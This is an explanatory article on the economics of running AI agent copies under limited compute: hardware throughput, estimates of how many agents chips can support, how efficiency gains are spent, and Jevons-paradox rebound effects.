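# Competition and selection among software agents when computing resources are limited and efficiency improves

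## Software agents, their copies and the compute they run on

A software agent is a running AI system that pursues a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a program's files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Most agents now run on large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. People can copy agents at will, but each running copy needs computing power, and the world has a limited number of chips at any moment. The people and firms running these copies therefore compete for hardware, and that competition changes whenever engineers find a way to run an agent with less computing power. Economists have analyzed this competition in terms of prices and wages. Other writers have used ideas from evolutionary biology to ask which kinds of agent would come to make up the population.

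### A hundred copies of one agent

In Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance, describes Grimm, an internal tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Grimm puts from two to more than a hundred instances of Anthropic's language model Claude to work on one development machine. The instances can message each other, and a person directs them through a web page. With ordinary coding tools, McKenzie could sensibly run two or three instances at a time, and he lost many hours waiting for them. With Grimm, a short text message to a manager process adds an instance within seconds, and adding ten takes about as long as adding one.

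Suppose a developer asks for a hundred copies of an agent to clear a backlog of bugs. Each copy is a running instance of the agent, with its own bug to fix and its own record of what it has read and done so far. All the copies share a single model, a very large file of numbers. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a copy reads or writes anything. The text it reads and writes is measured in tokens, units about the length of a short word. BOND, in a presentation for investors, quotes OpenAI's ratio of 100 tokens to about 75 words. Model providers usually charge by the token.

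The hundred copies behave alike because they inherit the same model, the same training recipe and the same prompt (the instructions a copy reads before it starts). A lineage is the set of all copies with a common inheritance, including later variants. For instance, McKenzie told Grimm that agents doing quick fixes should pool their changes every few hours. Such an instruction reaches every later copy until someone changes it, and that change starts a new variant within the lineage. Such inheritance is one of the conditions for natural selection.

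### Cheap to copy, costly to run

Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), but each running instance needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. A firm with a trained model can therefore add copies without paying for training again, whereas each additional human expert needs a separate education. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel concludes that a company could sensibly spend far more on training an AI worker than on training any person, because it can spread the cost over thousands of copies.

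In McKenzie's example, the development machine holds the files and tools, but the model runs on specialised chips in data centres. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Chips and their running time are usually called "compute". If one copy uses a chip's full capacity for an hour, no other copy can use that chip during that hour.

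Copies of an agent can share hardware up to a point. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The model takes up about 500 gigabytes, a small part of the rack's memory. A new copy joins a batch of requests that the rack processes together, so the model does not have to be loaded again. First the chips read the copy's whole input and store intermediate results for every token, about 280 megabytes for an input of 8,000 tokens. Then they write the output one token at a time, and for each new token they must fetch both the model's weights and the copy's stored results from memory. Fetching the weights once serves the entire batch, but the chips must fetch the stored results and do most of the arithmetic separately for each copy.

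For B copies that each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, Epoch AI arrives at this approximate time for one full round:

time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

The 869 is the shared cost of fetching the model. Everything else grows with the number of copies. Putting in three batch sizes gives the following:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
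|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,090 | about 109,000 |
| 870 | about 770 | about 667,000 |
| 1,740 | about 380 | about 667,000 |

Up to roughly 870 copies, each added copy mostly uses capacity that would otherwise be idle and slows the others only a little. Past that point the rack's total output stops rising, so any tokens one copy gains are lost to the others. These speeds are idealised. When Epoch AI fitted a fuller version of the model to 111 real test runs, its estimate for the rack fell from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Longer inputs also lower the turning point, from 870 copies to 130 when inputs are 25,000 tokens, which is about average for coding agents.

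So the hundred bug-fixers might fit on one rack with little conflict if nobody else wanted it, but on a busy provider's hardware, others do want it.

### Doing the same work with less

An efficiency gain is a reduction in the compute needed to do a given task at a given quality. These gains come from better chips, better serving software and smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones.

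Better memory matters as well as faster arithmetic, as the rack example suggests, and so do better links between chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common low-precision kind, grew only 2.6-fold.

Serving software controls how the chips are used. One widely used technique, speculative decoding, pairs the main model with a much smaller "draft" model. The draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that agree with its own predictions. Each accepted token saves one slow read from memory. Epoch AI estimates that the technique multiplies a rack's total output by 1.6 to 2, with no new hardware. It helps only while memory is the bottleneck, so it does less for a rack that is already short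 of arithmetic capacity.

The last source of efficiency gains is the models themselves. Better training methods let a small model do what only a large one could do before, and a small model needs less memory and arithmetic per token. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures of performance.

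Nobody outside the AI companies sees how much compute each answer takes, so most estimates of how fast efficiency improves rely on prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates over about three years. That cost fell by 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, a model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025 scored 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science questions at about 30 cents a question, and just under eighteen months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls at a rate of around 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

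The 13-fold figure is a good measure of the cheapest route to a fixed test score, but it is less reliable as a measure of other things. Part of the fall may come from shrinking profit margins, which save buyers money without saving compute. Roodman and Bye themselves suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study with falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another with falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on a harder one.

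*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) presents a sharper challenge, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. With quality held constant, prices fell by slightly more than half per year, far less than a factor of 13. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, increased the number of tokens faster than the price per token fell. The two results can both be true, since the cheapest way to do last year's work has become far cheaper, while many buyers have spent the savings on longer and presumably better work.

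### What a gain can buy

One identity ties these quantities together:

number of agents = compute available for agents ÷ compute per agent

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use a slightly different form of this identity to estimate how many agents future hardware could support. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, and multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The identity is true by definition, so it can't be used for prediction without values for the two terms on the right.

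The compute available for agents is only part of the world's stock, since training and other services use the same chips. Li and Bye assume that 20 per cent of the total serves paying customers, to keep their revenue estimate cautious. A better chip can count either as more compute or as less compute per agent, but not as both.

Compute per agent is largely a design choice. It depends on the model, how much the agent has to read, and how fast its owner wants it to work. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor had groups of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. In some runs one model did everything, while in others an expensive model planned the work and a cheap, fast one carried it out. Quality was similar in every mix, but costs "varied enormously".

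Now let the hundred bug-fixing copies fill a set of chips completely, and let engineers cut the compute behind each token to a quarter. The developer has four ways to use the gain:

- run 400 copies on the same chips;
- keep 100 copies and let each one think more, by writing four times as many tokens per bug in the same time;
- keep 100 copies and have each one finish in a quarter of the time;
- change nothing about the work and give up three quarters of the chips.

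Mixtures are possible too, and a little algebra keeps track of them. Let g be the efficiency gain, here 4. Let n be the factor by which the number of agents changes, h the factor for tokens per task, v the factor for tasks per agent per hour, and m the factor for total compute used. Then, as long as costs stay proportional to tokens,

n × h × v = g × m

After a fourfold efficiency gain, twice as many agents, each thinking twice as long per task at an unchanged pace, use the same amount of compute as before (2 × 2 × 1 = 4 × 1). If they think three times as long, they use 50% more compute than before the gain (2 × 3 × 1 = 4 × 1.5). When greater efficiency raises total use in this way, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

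When compute is fixed, running more agents leaves less compute for each one to think. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a developer that has just trained a model and now uses the training chips to run it. If each copy needs a hundred times as much inference to perform well, the developer can run the model on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same point about the number of copies. In practice, doubling how much each agent writes often cuts the number of agents by more than half, because each agent also has more to reread and a rack can hold far fewer long records than short ones.

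A provider that wants faster answers must put fewer copies in each batch, and below the turning point this reduces the rack's total output. Customers will still pay for the speed if, like McKenzie with a single coding agent, they would otherwise sit and wait.

A similar choice arises in training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, found that cheaper training lets more developers afford a model of a given standard and also lets each developer afford a better model than before. The technology leaves the split open, both for training and for agents. The split depends on what people will pay for an extra agent, a more careful one or a quicker one, and on what else they could do with the chips.

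Three questions remain. How many agents will run on the available hardware as each one needs less compute? Will their total compute use rise or fall? Which agents will get compute when there isn't enough for every copy someone wants to run?

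## How many agents a given stock of compute can run

Estimating how many agents a stock of chips can run requires an assumption about how much compute each agent uses. For OpenAI's hardware in late 2025, different assumptions give estimates from about 100,000 to about 80 million agents.

### From operations to digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. A digital worker here means enough AI computation to match one person's output in a working day, on tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 can already do. The calculation converts chips to tokens, then tokens to working days.

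Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. It assumes that about 44 per cent of this, or about 480,000 H100s, runs models for users, and that the rest is used for training and experiments. At full speed an H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 480,000 of them could do about 8 × 10²⁵ a day. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that they run at 5 to 30 per cent of full speed and estimates a total of about 10²⁵ operations a day.

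A language model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers set during training). OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size, but Epoch AI guesses that the model uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token. Each token would then take 100 to 600 billion operations, and the daily compute budget would be enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens. A second estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens, and programs that call the model directly add perhaps a quarter more, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

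Converting tokens to workers is the least certain step. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If one GPT-5 token were worth one token of human thought, OpenAI's output of 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 80 million people. The second method comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can handle by the time a person would need. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. An eight-hour day's work then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI gets a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

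METR's measure seems better because it counts the tokens actually used to finish a job, though it covers only software. Translation, for example, takes GPT-5 far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill. With either measure, the 7 million figure describes how much work the same chips could do if OpenAI switched them to such tasks, not how many agents are running, since four fifths of the tokens in the usage estimate were chat replies.

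An older method divides compute by the assumed power of a human brain, often 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing 10²⁵ by that gives roughly 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than 7 million. (Epoch AI's post puts the gap at 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.) A factor of three arises because the method counts 24 hours of brain activity a day, while the digital worker has to match only eight. The remaining factor of about 20 arises because GPT-5, on tasks it can do, uses far fewer operations for an hour's work than the brain supposedly uses in an hour. The method is a poor guide to how many agents a data centre can run, because the brain figure is very uncertain and brains also spend effort on seeing and moving.

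### Other counts

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects several earlier estimates. One is by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, who estimated how many copies of a finished model OpenAI could run on the chips that trained it. GPT-4's training supposedly took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which Davidson spread over 115 days to get 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson treated 10 tokens a second as one copy working at a human pace, so the chips could run 300,000 copies. He assumed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training then takes a hundred times the compute, but generating each token takes only ten times as much, so the number of copies grows tenfold.

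Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the inference chips that exist by the time AI can do any professional's work to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He made the more generous assumption that efficiency gains would hold the cost per token flat as models grew. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described reusing the training hardware to run millions of instances, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

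Such figures differ mostly because they use different units. The table below expresses OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations and 19 trillion tokens a day in five units. The second row uses the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks customers will accept.

| Unit | What one unit uses | How many OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| A brain running all day | 9 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 100,000 |
| A session writing 35 tokens a second all day | 3 million tokens | about 6 million |
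| A working day of METR's software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Davidson's copy, at 10 tokens a second all day | 864,000 tokens | about 22 million |
| A working day of human thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |

More recent counts are larger, partly because they cover more hardware. Li and Bye count the continuously running sessions that could be supported by all the chips manufacturers worldwide could make from 2025 through 2027. They start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many chips can be built. They estimate that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40,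 so the range corresponds to roughly 33 to 167 million sessions. On a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as an upper bound.

These figures all measure capacity. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) instead counts agents in use, and gives 4.95 million active agents in China in 2026. That number would stay the same even if every agent moved to a model that needed ten times as much compute.

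### Memory and the length of the record

Davidson divided the available operations by the operations needed per token. This counts only arithmetic and leaves out the memory that each agent's record (everything it has read and written so far) takes up.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the output of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips (GB200 and GB300) that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that all of them serve the open model Kimi K2.6, with at least 35 tokens per second for each user and 1,000 tokens of output per request. The last column below divides total output in tokens per second by 35 to give the number of sessions that could run at that minimum speed.

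| Input per request | Output of all the chips per second | Sessions at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

From the first row to the last, the input grows 16-fold and the number of sessions falls 40-fold. The model has to process 16 times as much text before it writes anything. It also has to compare each token with all the tokens before it, and the computation for this grows with the square of the input length. With short inputs, the chips of late 2025 could already run more sessions of Kimi K2.6 than the number of top-tier agents Li and Bye expect three years of chip production to support, so the choice of model and the length of the input can affect the number of agents more than years of chip production.

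The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI modelled each request as starting from scratch, whereas an agent adds a little to the same record each turn. A provider that keeps the stored results from earlier turns has to process only the new text. This saves arithmetic but uses more memory. At Kimi K2.6's rate of about 280 megabytes per 8,000 tokens, a record of 100,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and after loading the model it has room for at most 3,700 such records.

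A chip can improve in one respect without benefiting some agents. A GB300 rack does 50% more arithmetic than a GB200 rack and holds about 50% more data, but it reads its memory no faster, and memory speed limits how fast agents can write tokens. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents' need for arithmetic, relative to memory size and speed, varies substantially with the type of task, the model's design and the serving software, so no single conversion rate from chips to agents can hold for all of them.

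Nvidia's figures for its next platform, Vera Rubin, vary just as much. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 system on recorded agent sessions. Three months later, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports gains on another test of more than 10 times for agents and up to 2 times for training. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) reports that memory per chip rose by only about 3 per cent, while agent output per dollar rose by up to 30 times on AgentX, a benchmark that replays the shape of real coding sessions with the text stripped out (SemiAnalysis, *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*). These are a vendor's best cases, but memory size can't explain a factor of 30. Much of the gain must come from using the memory better, by shrinking what the chips store and moving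 it to the right place in time.

The best estimate for the world's whole stock is still the November 2026 figure of 4.6-fold annual growth in agent capacity. It relies on an index that Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built to compare chips. Raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, so each unit of it supported nearly 80 per cent more agent work each year. Six months earlier, Epoch AI projected 3.4-fold annual growth for a fixed model and a fixed input length. Both estimates of agent capacity growth are below the roughly tenfold annual growth in the tokens that providers process.

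### Agents per megawatt

Many data centres can get chips more easily than electricity, so it is useful for them to know how many agents a given power supply can run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measures this. The firm, which tests AI models and hardware, recorded coding agents as they fixed problems in public software projects. The sessions last up to 200 turns and grow past 100,000 tokens. To test a system, the firm replays these sessions as simulated agents, doubles the number of agents until the service becomes too slow, and then narrows the range to find the largest number the system can sustain. It divides that number by the power the chips draw during the test to get agents per megawatt.

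DeepSeek V4 Pro has three standards for what counts as "too slow". Each agent must get at least 20 tokens a second and wait no more than ten seconds for the first one, or 60 tokens a second with a five-second wait, or 180 with a three-second wait. The speed must hold for three quarters of requests and the waiting time for 95 per cent. A provider that sells slow agents can therefore claim many more of them from the same building.

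Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a previous-generation chip. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4. The GB300 runs 41 times as many agents per chip but only 24 times as many per megawatt, because it draws more power. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since Nvidia submitted the GB300's software settings and Artificial Analysis put together the H200's.

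At 61,400 agents per megawatt, a gigawatt of chip power would run about 61 million agents. A gigawatt data centre would run fewer, since the measure leaves out the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis had changed the primary result in its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* to total tokens per second, plotted against the speed each agent gets. This curve shows the trade-off between the speed of each agent and the number of agents, which a single count does not show.

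### What counts as one agent

All these counts treat an agent as one running session, a definition that is clear while the session is generating text but less clear while the agent waits for a person to answer a question. A waiting agent does no arithmetic, but its record may still take up gigabytes of fast memory, and NVIDIA (2026) lists idle sessions among the things that use up this scarce space. The provider can move the record to ordinary memory or to disk, as SemiAnalysis describes for long conversations, or delete the stored results and recompute them later. An agent whose record is on disk does not compete for a processor. The benchmarks barely cover this case. Artificial Analysis simulates the pauses while an agent's tools run, but these last about a second, and five seconds at most. A count of open sessions could therefore be many times larger than a count of sessions that are using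 a chip.

Subagents also make it harder to count agents. Koparkar describes an agent that researches a company for an investor and calls in a second agent to compare the company with its rivals. The investor sees one agent, but the hardware has to hold two records, perhaps with only one active if the first agent waits for the second to finish. Splitting a job among ten subagents multiplies the number of sessions by about ten without necessarily adding any work. Counting sessions makes sense for questions about competition for hardware, because each session needs its own memory and processor time. For questions about inheritance, the investor's two agents may belong to a single lineage.

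A rack that serves a batch of 870 users at once should count as 870 in the identity, because each session has its own task and takes up capacity. Another way of counting would treat the rack as running a single AI system, since it has loaded the model only once. Not every session belongs to an agent, however. For example, generating a one-line summary above a page of search results uses the same kind of chip but doesn't involve pursuing a task over many steps.

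### More copies or more thinking

Suppose we have settled what counts as one agent, and engineers then reduce the compute each agent needs. A simple model shows when the owner of the compute should run more copies and when they should let each copy think longer.

Let a firm have a large supply of identical tasks, one agent to a task. An agent that gets q units of compute produces a result worth v(q). The firm has C units altogether, so it can run N = C/q agents, and the total value is

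N × v(q) = C × v(q)/q

The firm should choose the q that maximizes v(q)/q, the value per unit of compute. C multiplies the result but doesn't affect that choice. If the firm's compute goes four times as far, it should therefore run four times as many agents and let each one think for as long as before.

For example, let v(q) = q²/(1 + q²). With this formula a little thinking achieves almost nothing, a moderate amount achieves a good deal, and beyond that the returns shrink. With 100 units of compute, the firm's options include these:

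| Compute per agent | Agents | Value of each result | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.94 | 24 |

The best choice is 100 agents with one unit each, which produce a total value of 50. After a fourfold efficiency gain, the firm has the equivalent of 400 units and can run 400 agents, which quadruples the total to 200. But if there are only 100 tasks, the firm can use the extra compute only to let each agent think more. Each agent then gets 4 units and produces a result worth 0.94, so the total is 94, not quite double the original value.

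Worthwhile tasks usually run out gradually, with each new task worth less than the last. In the example, once each of the 100 agents has 4 units of compute, giving an agent one more unit adds less than 0.03 to the value of its result. The same unit spent on a new task of the original kind would yield 0.5. With this formula, at least, the firm therefore does better to use extra compute to run copies on new tasks, even when those tasks are worth only about 6 per cent as much as the original ones.

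This result assumes that an efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for everything an agent does in the same proportion, which is often untrue on real hardware. An agent has to read its instructions and files before it can think. Let f be the fixed amount of compute this reading takes, and let the value of q units of thinking be v(q) = √q, so that returns diminish from the start. The firm then maximises √q/(q + f), which is greatest when q = f, so each agent should use as much compute for thinking as for reading. If reading and thinking both come to need a quarter of the compute, the number of agents quadruples as before. If only thinking does, the firm does best by letting each agent think four times as much, and the number of agents doesn't change. Speculative decoding is roughly this second kind of gain, since it speeds up writing but not reading.

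The shape of v can also change, so Zhu's finding that the price of a completed task stopped falling does not necessarily contradict the model. Developers had trained reasoning models to make good use of longer working, which raises the value of extra thinking, and with it the best q, whatever happens to C. Buyers had also moved on to harder tasks, for which a short answer is worth nothing. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, according to which agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. The model predicts what happens when compute gets cheaper and the kind of task stays the same, but few kinds of task have stayed the same in AI so far.

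### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

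At the GB300's 57.5 agents per chip, ten thousand agents would fit on about 174 chips, less than three racks. The real number of chips was presumably much higher, because OpenAI's model probably took much more compute to run than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and agents working on a proof write much more than agents fixing bugs. A large company could still do many such runs at once.

All the copies in the run worked towards one result, so it doesn't fit the simple model, in which every agent has its own task. A second proof of the same theorem would have added little. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the key idea. Then 10,000 agents have a 63 per cent chance of success, and 40,000 agents have a 98 per cent chance, so four times the compute makes success about one and a half times as likely. Copies of one model also tend to try the same approaches and get stuck in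 the same places, so extra copies help less. Agents that share partial results, however, can do better than independent ones.

Running many copies saves time. A thousand agents would have needed 37 days for the same number of agent-hours, and a single agent would have needed about 100 years. It is impossible to tell from one run whether 1,000 agents with ten times as long to think would have done better or worse. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel can dramatically increase what AI can do. The Navier–Stokes run is good evidence against that view for problems that split into thousands of separate lines of attack. More copies help much less when each step has to wait for the one before, and an owner with spare compute then has more reason to use it for faster or deeper thinking.

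## When greater efficiency raises total compute use

When agents need less compute for each task, their owners may rent more chips, because each chip now does more for its price, or they may give some up. Whether total compute use rises or falls depends on the sum of these decisions. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1860s, beginning with coal.

### Jevons and the coal supply

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase coal use in Victorian Britain, which depended on coal. Many people hoped that efficiency would make the supply last longer, an idea he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". He started from an identity like the one for agents: an industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average tons each one burns. If ironmakers learn to smelt with less coal, their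 profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Jevons argued that the number of furnaces eventually grows so much that together they burn more coal than before.

In Scotland, for example, ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third. Their total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Better smelting probably didn't cause all of that growth, because Britain was also building railways and iron ships and would have needed more iron anyway.

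Efficiency can also create new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that it "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Over the next century engineers got about ten times as much work from each bushel of coal, and steam power spread to mines, factories and railways. Similarly, a job that is too expensive to give to an agent today uses no compute, but starts to use some once the price falls far enough.

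Jevons allowed an exception for households, which he thought could permanently reduce their coal use with some loss of comfort. Home fires accounted for about a third of all coal use. He also conceded that coal use might fall within a single industry, though he expected growth in other industries to make up for it. More efficient bug-fixing might likewise reduce the compute used to fix bugs while increasing the compute used for software as a whole.

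According to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, the Jevons paradox became popular again when Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella responded to the Chinese model DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that spending on compute will probably grow, even as a share of GDP, whereas many people had concluded from DeepSeek's low costs that AI companies would need fewer chips.

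### Kinds of rebound

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but because cooling is now cheaper, the owner runs it a little more and uses 1 of those 10, a rebound of 10 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is called the Jevons paradox, or backfire.

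Dimitropoulos and Sorrell (2006), in *The Rebound Effect*, distinguish three ways in which this can happen:

- A direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper. A firm whose coding agents need less compute gives them more bugs to fix.
- An indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else that uses the same resource. The firm might use the money to generate videos.
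- An economy-wide rebound comes from changes in prices and growth. Cheaper software lowers costs in other industries, which expand and buy more compute of their own.

Gillingham and colleagues found that reliable studies of driving and household electricity mostly imply direct rebounds of 5 to 40 per cent. Economy-wide estimates are much less certain. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) estimates a rebound close to 100 per cent in the United States within about three years, but also cites earlier American estimates of 13 per cent and 104 per cent. Santetti uses a statistical model to infer efficiency gains from changes in energy use that economic activity and energy prices don't explain, and then to estimate how long the savings last. Other temporary causes, such as a mild winter, could produce much the same pattern. Gillingham and colleagues conclude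 that research gives little support for backfire in energy use, though they consider the effects on growth poorly understood.

The 5 to 40 per cent range is a poor guide to AI. Drivers have limited time, and Dimitropoulos and Sorrell expect the rebound from better heating to fade quickly once a home is warmer than 22°C. Firms buy compute to make things they can sell, so it is more like the coal used in the furnaces Jevons described than coal used to heat a home.

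### Tasks, compute, energy and money

Claims about AI and the Jevons paradox often mix up the tasks done, the compute used, the energy used and the money spent. A better algorithm reduces the compute a task needs, and usually the energy too. A chip that draws less power for the same arithmetic saves energy but not compute. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that some causes of falling token prices, such as better chips and smaller models, save energy, while competition between providers only reduces their profit margins.

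The history of data centres shows why it matters whether one measures computation or energy use. In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that computation in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent from 2010 to 2018, while electricity use grew by only 6 per cent. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) gives a similar comparison, in which workload rose by 340 per cent and energy use by 20 to 70 per cent.

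From 2010 to 2018, electricity use per unit of computation fell by 84 per cent, but total electricity use rose by 6 per cent. Total use would have fallen by 84 per cent if demand for computation had stayed the same, so the apparent rebound was 107 per cent. This does not establish a Jevons paradox, because a true rebound includes only the growth that efficiency caused. People were also buying smartphones and starting to stream video in those years, and would have wanted more computation anyway. The same problem affects a Google figure cited in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), which shows that the company's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency.

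### Halving the compute per task

A small model can isolate the effect of efficiency. It uses the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each 1 per cent fall in price. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Let c be the compute each task needs, and let w be the compute rent, the market price of using one unit of compute for a given time. If compute is the only cost, a task costs w × c. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of tasks people buy is

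T = A(wc)^(−ε)

where A stands for the overall size of demand. Total compute use K is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute each one needs:

K = T × c = A w^(−ε) c^(1−ε)

The exponent 1 − ε combines two effects. Each task uses less compute, but people buy more tasks. Now suppose engineers halve c, and anyone can rent as much compute as they like at an unchanged rent:

| Elasticity ε | Tasks, compared with before | Compute, compared with before | Rebound |
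|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 183% |

In the first row, compute use falls by 29 per cent. It would have fallen by 50 per cent if people had bought no more tasks than before, so the rebound cancels 41 per cent of the expected saving. In the last row, demand grows so much that total compute use rises by 41 per cent. Spending changes by the same factor as compute use because the rent is constant.

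For very small efficiency gains, the rebound equals the elasticity. For a gain of any size g, it is (g^ε − 1)/(g − 1). With an elasticity of 0.5, a 13-fold gain like the yearly gain Roodman and Bye found for fixed test scores would produce a rebound of only 22 per cent. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for energy. If a gain saves a fraction η of the resource per task, demand must grow by η/(1 − η) for total use to stay the same. Halving the resource used per task therefore requires 100 per cent more tasks, and a 13-fold gain requires 1,200 per cent more.

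Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, arrive at nearly the same threshold by considering Bitcoin mining. Miners earn rewards by doing arithmetic that has no other use. If they instead did computations that customers want, the rewards would subsidise those computations and lower their price. In one example, demand has an elasticity of 3 and the rewards equal a quarter of spending on useful computation. Total electricity use rises by 20 per cent, even though the useless arithmetic has stopped. If demand were inelastic, electricity use would fall.

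It isn't clear whether demand for AI is elastic enough for greater efficiency to raise total compute use. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Pass (2026) expects demand for inference to be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but the elasticity estimates that Hull and Sattath collect for ordinary cloud computing range from below 1 to above 1.

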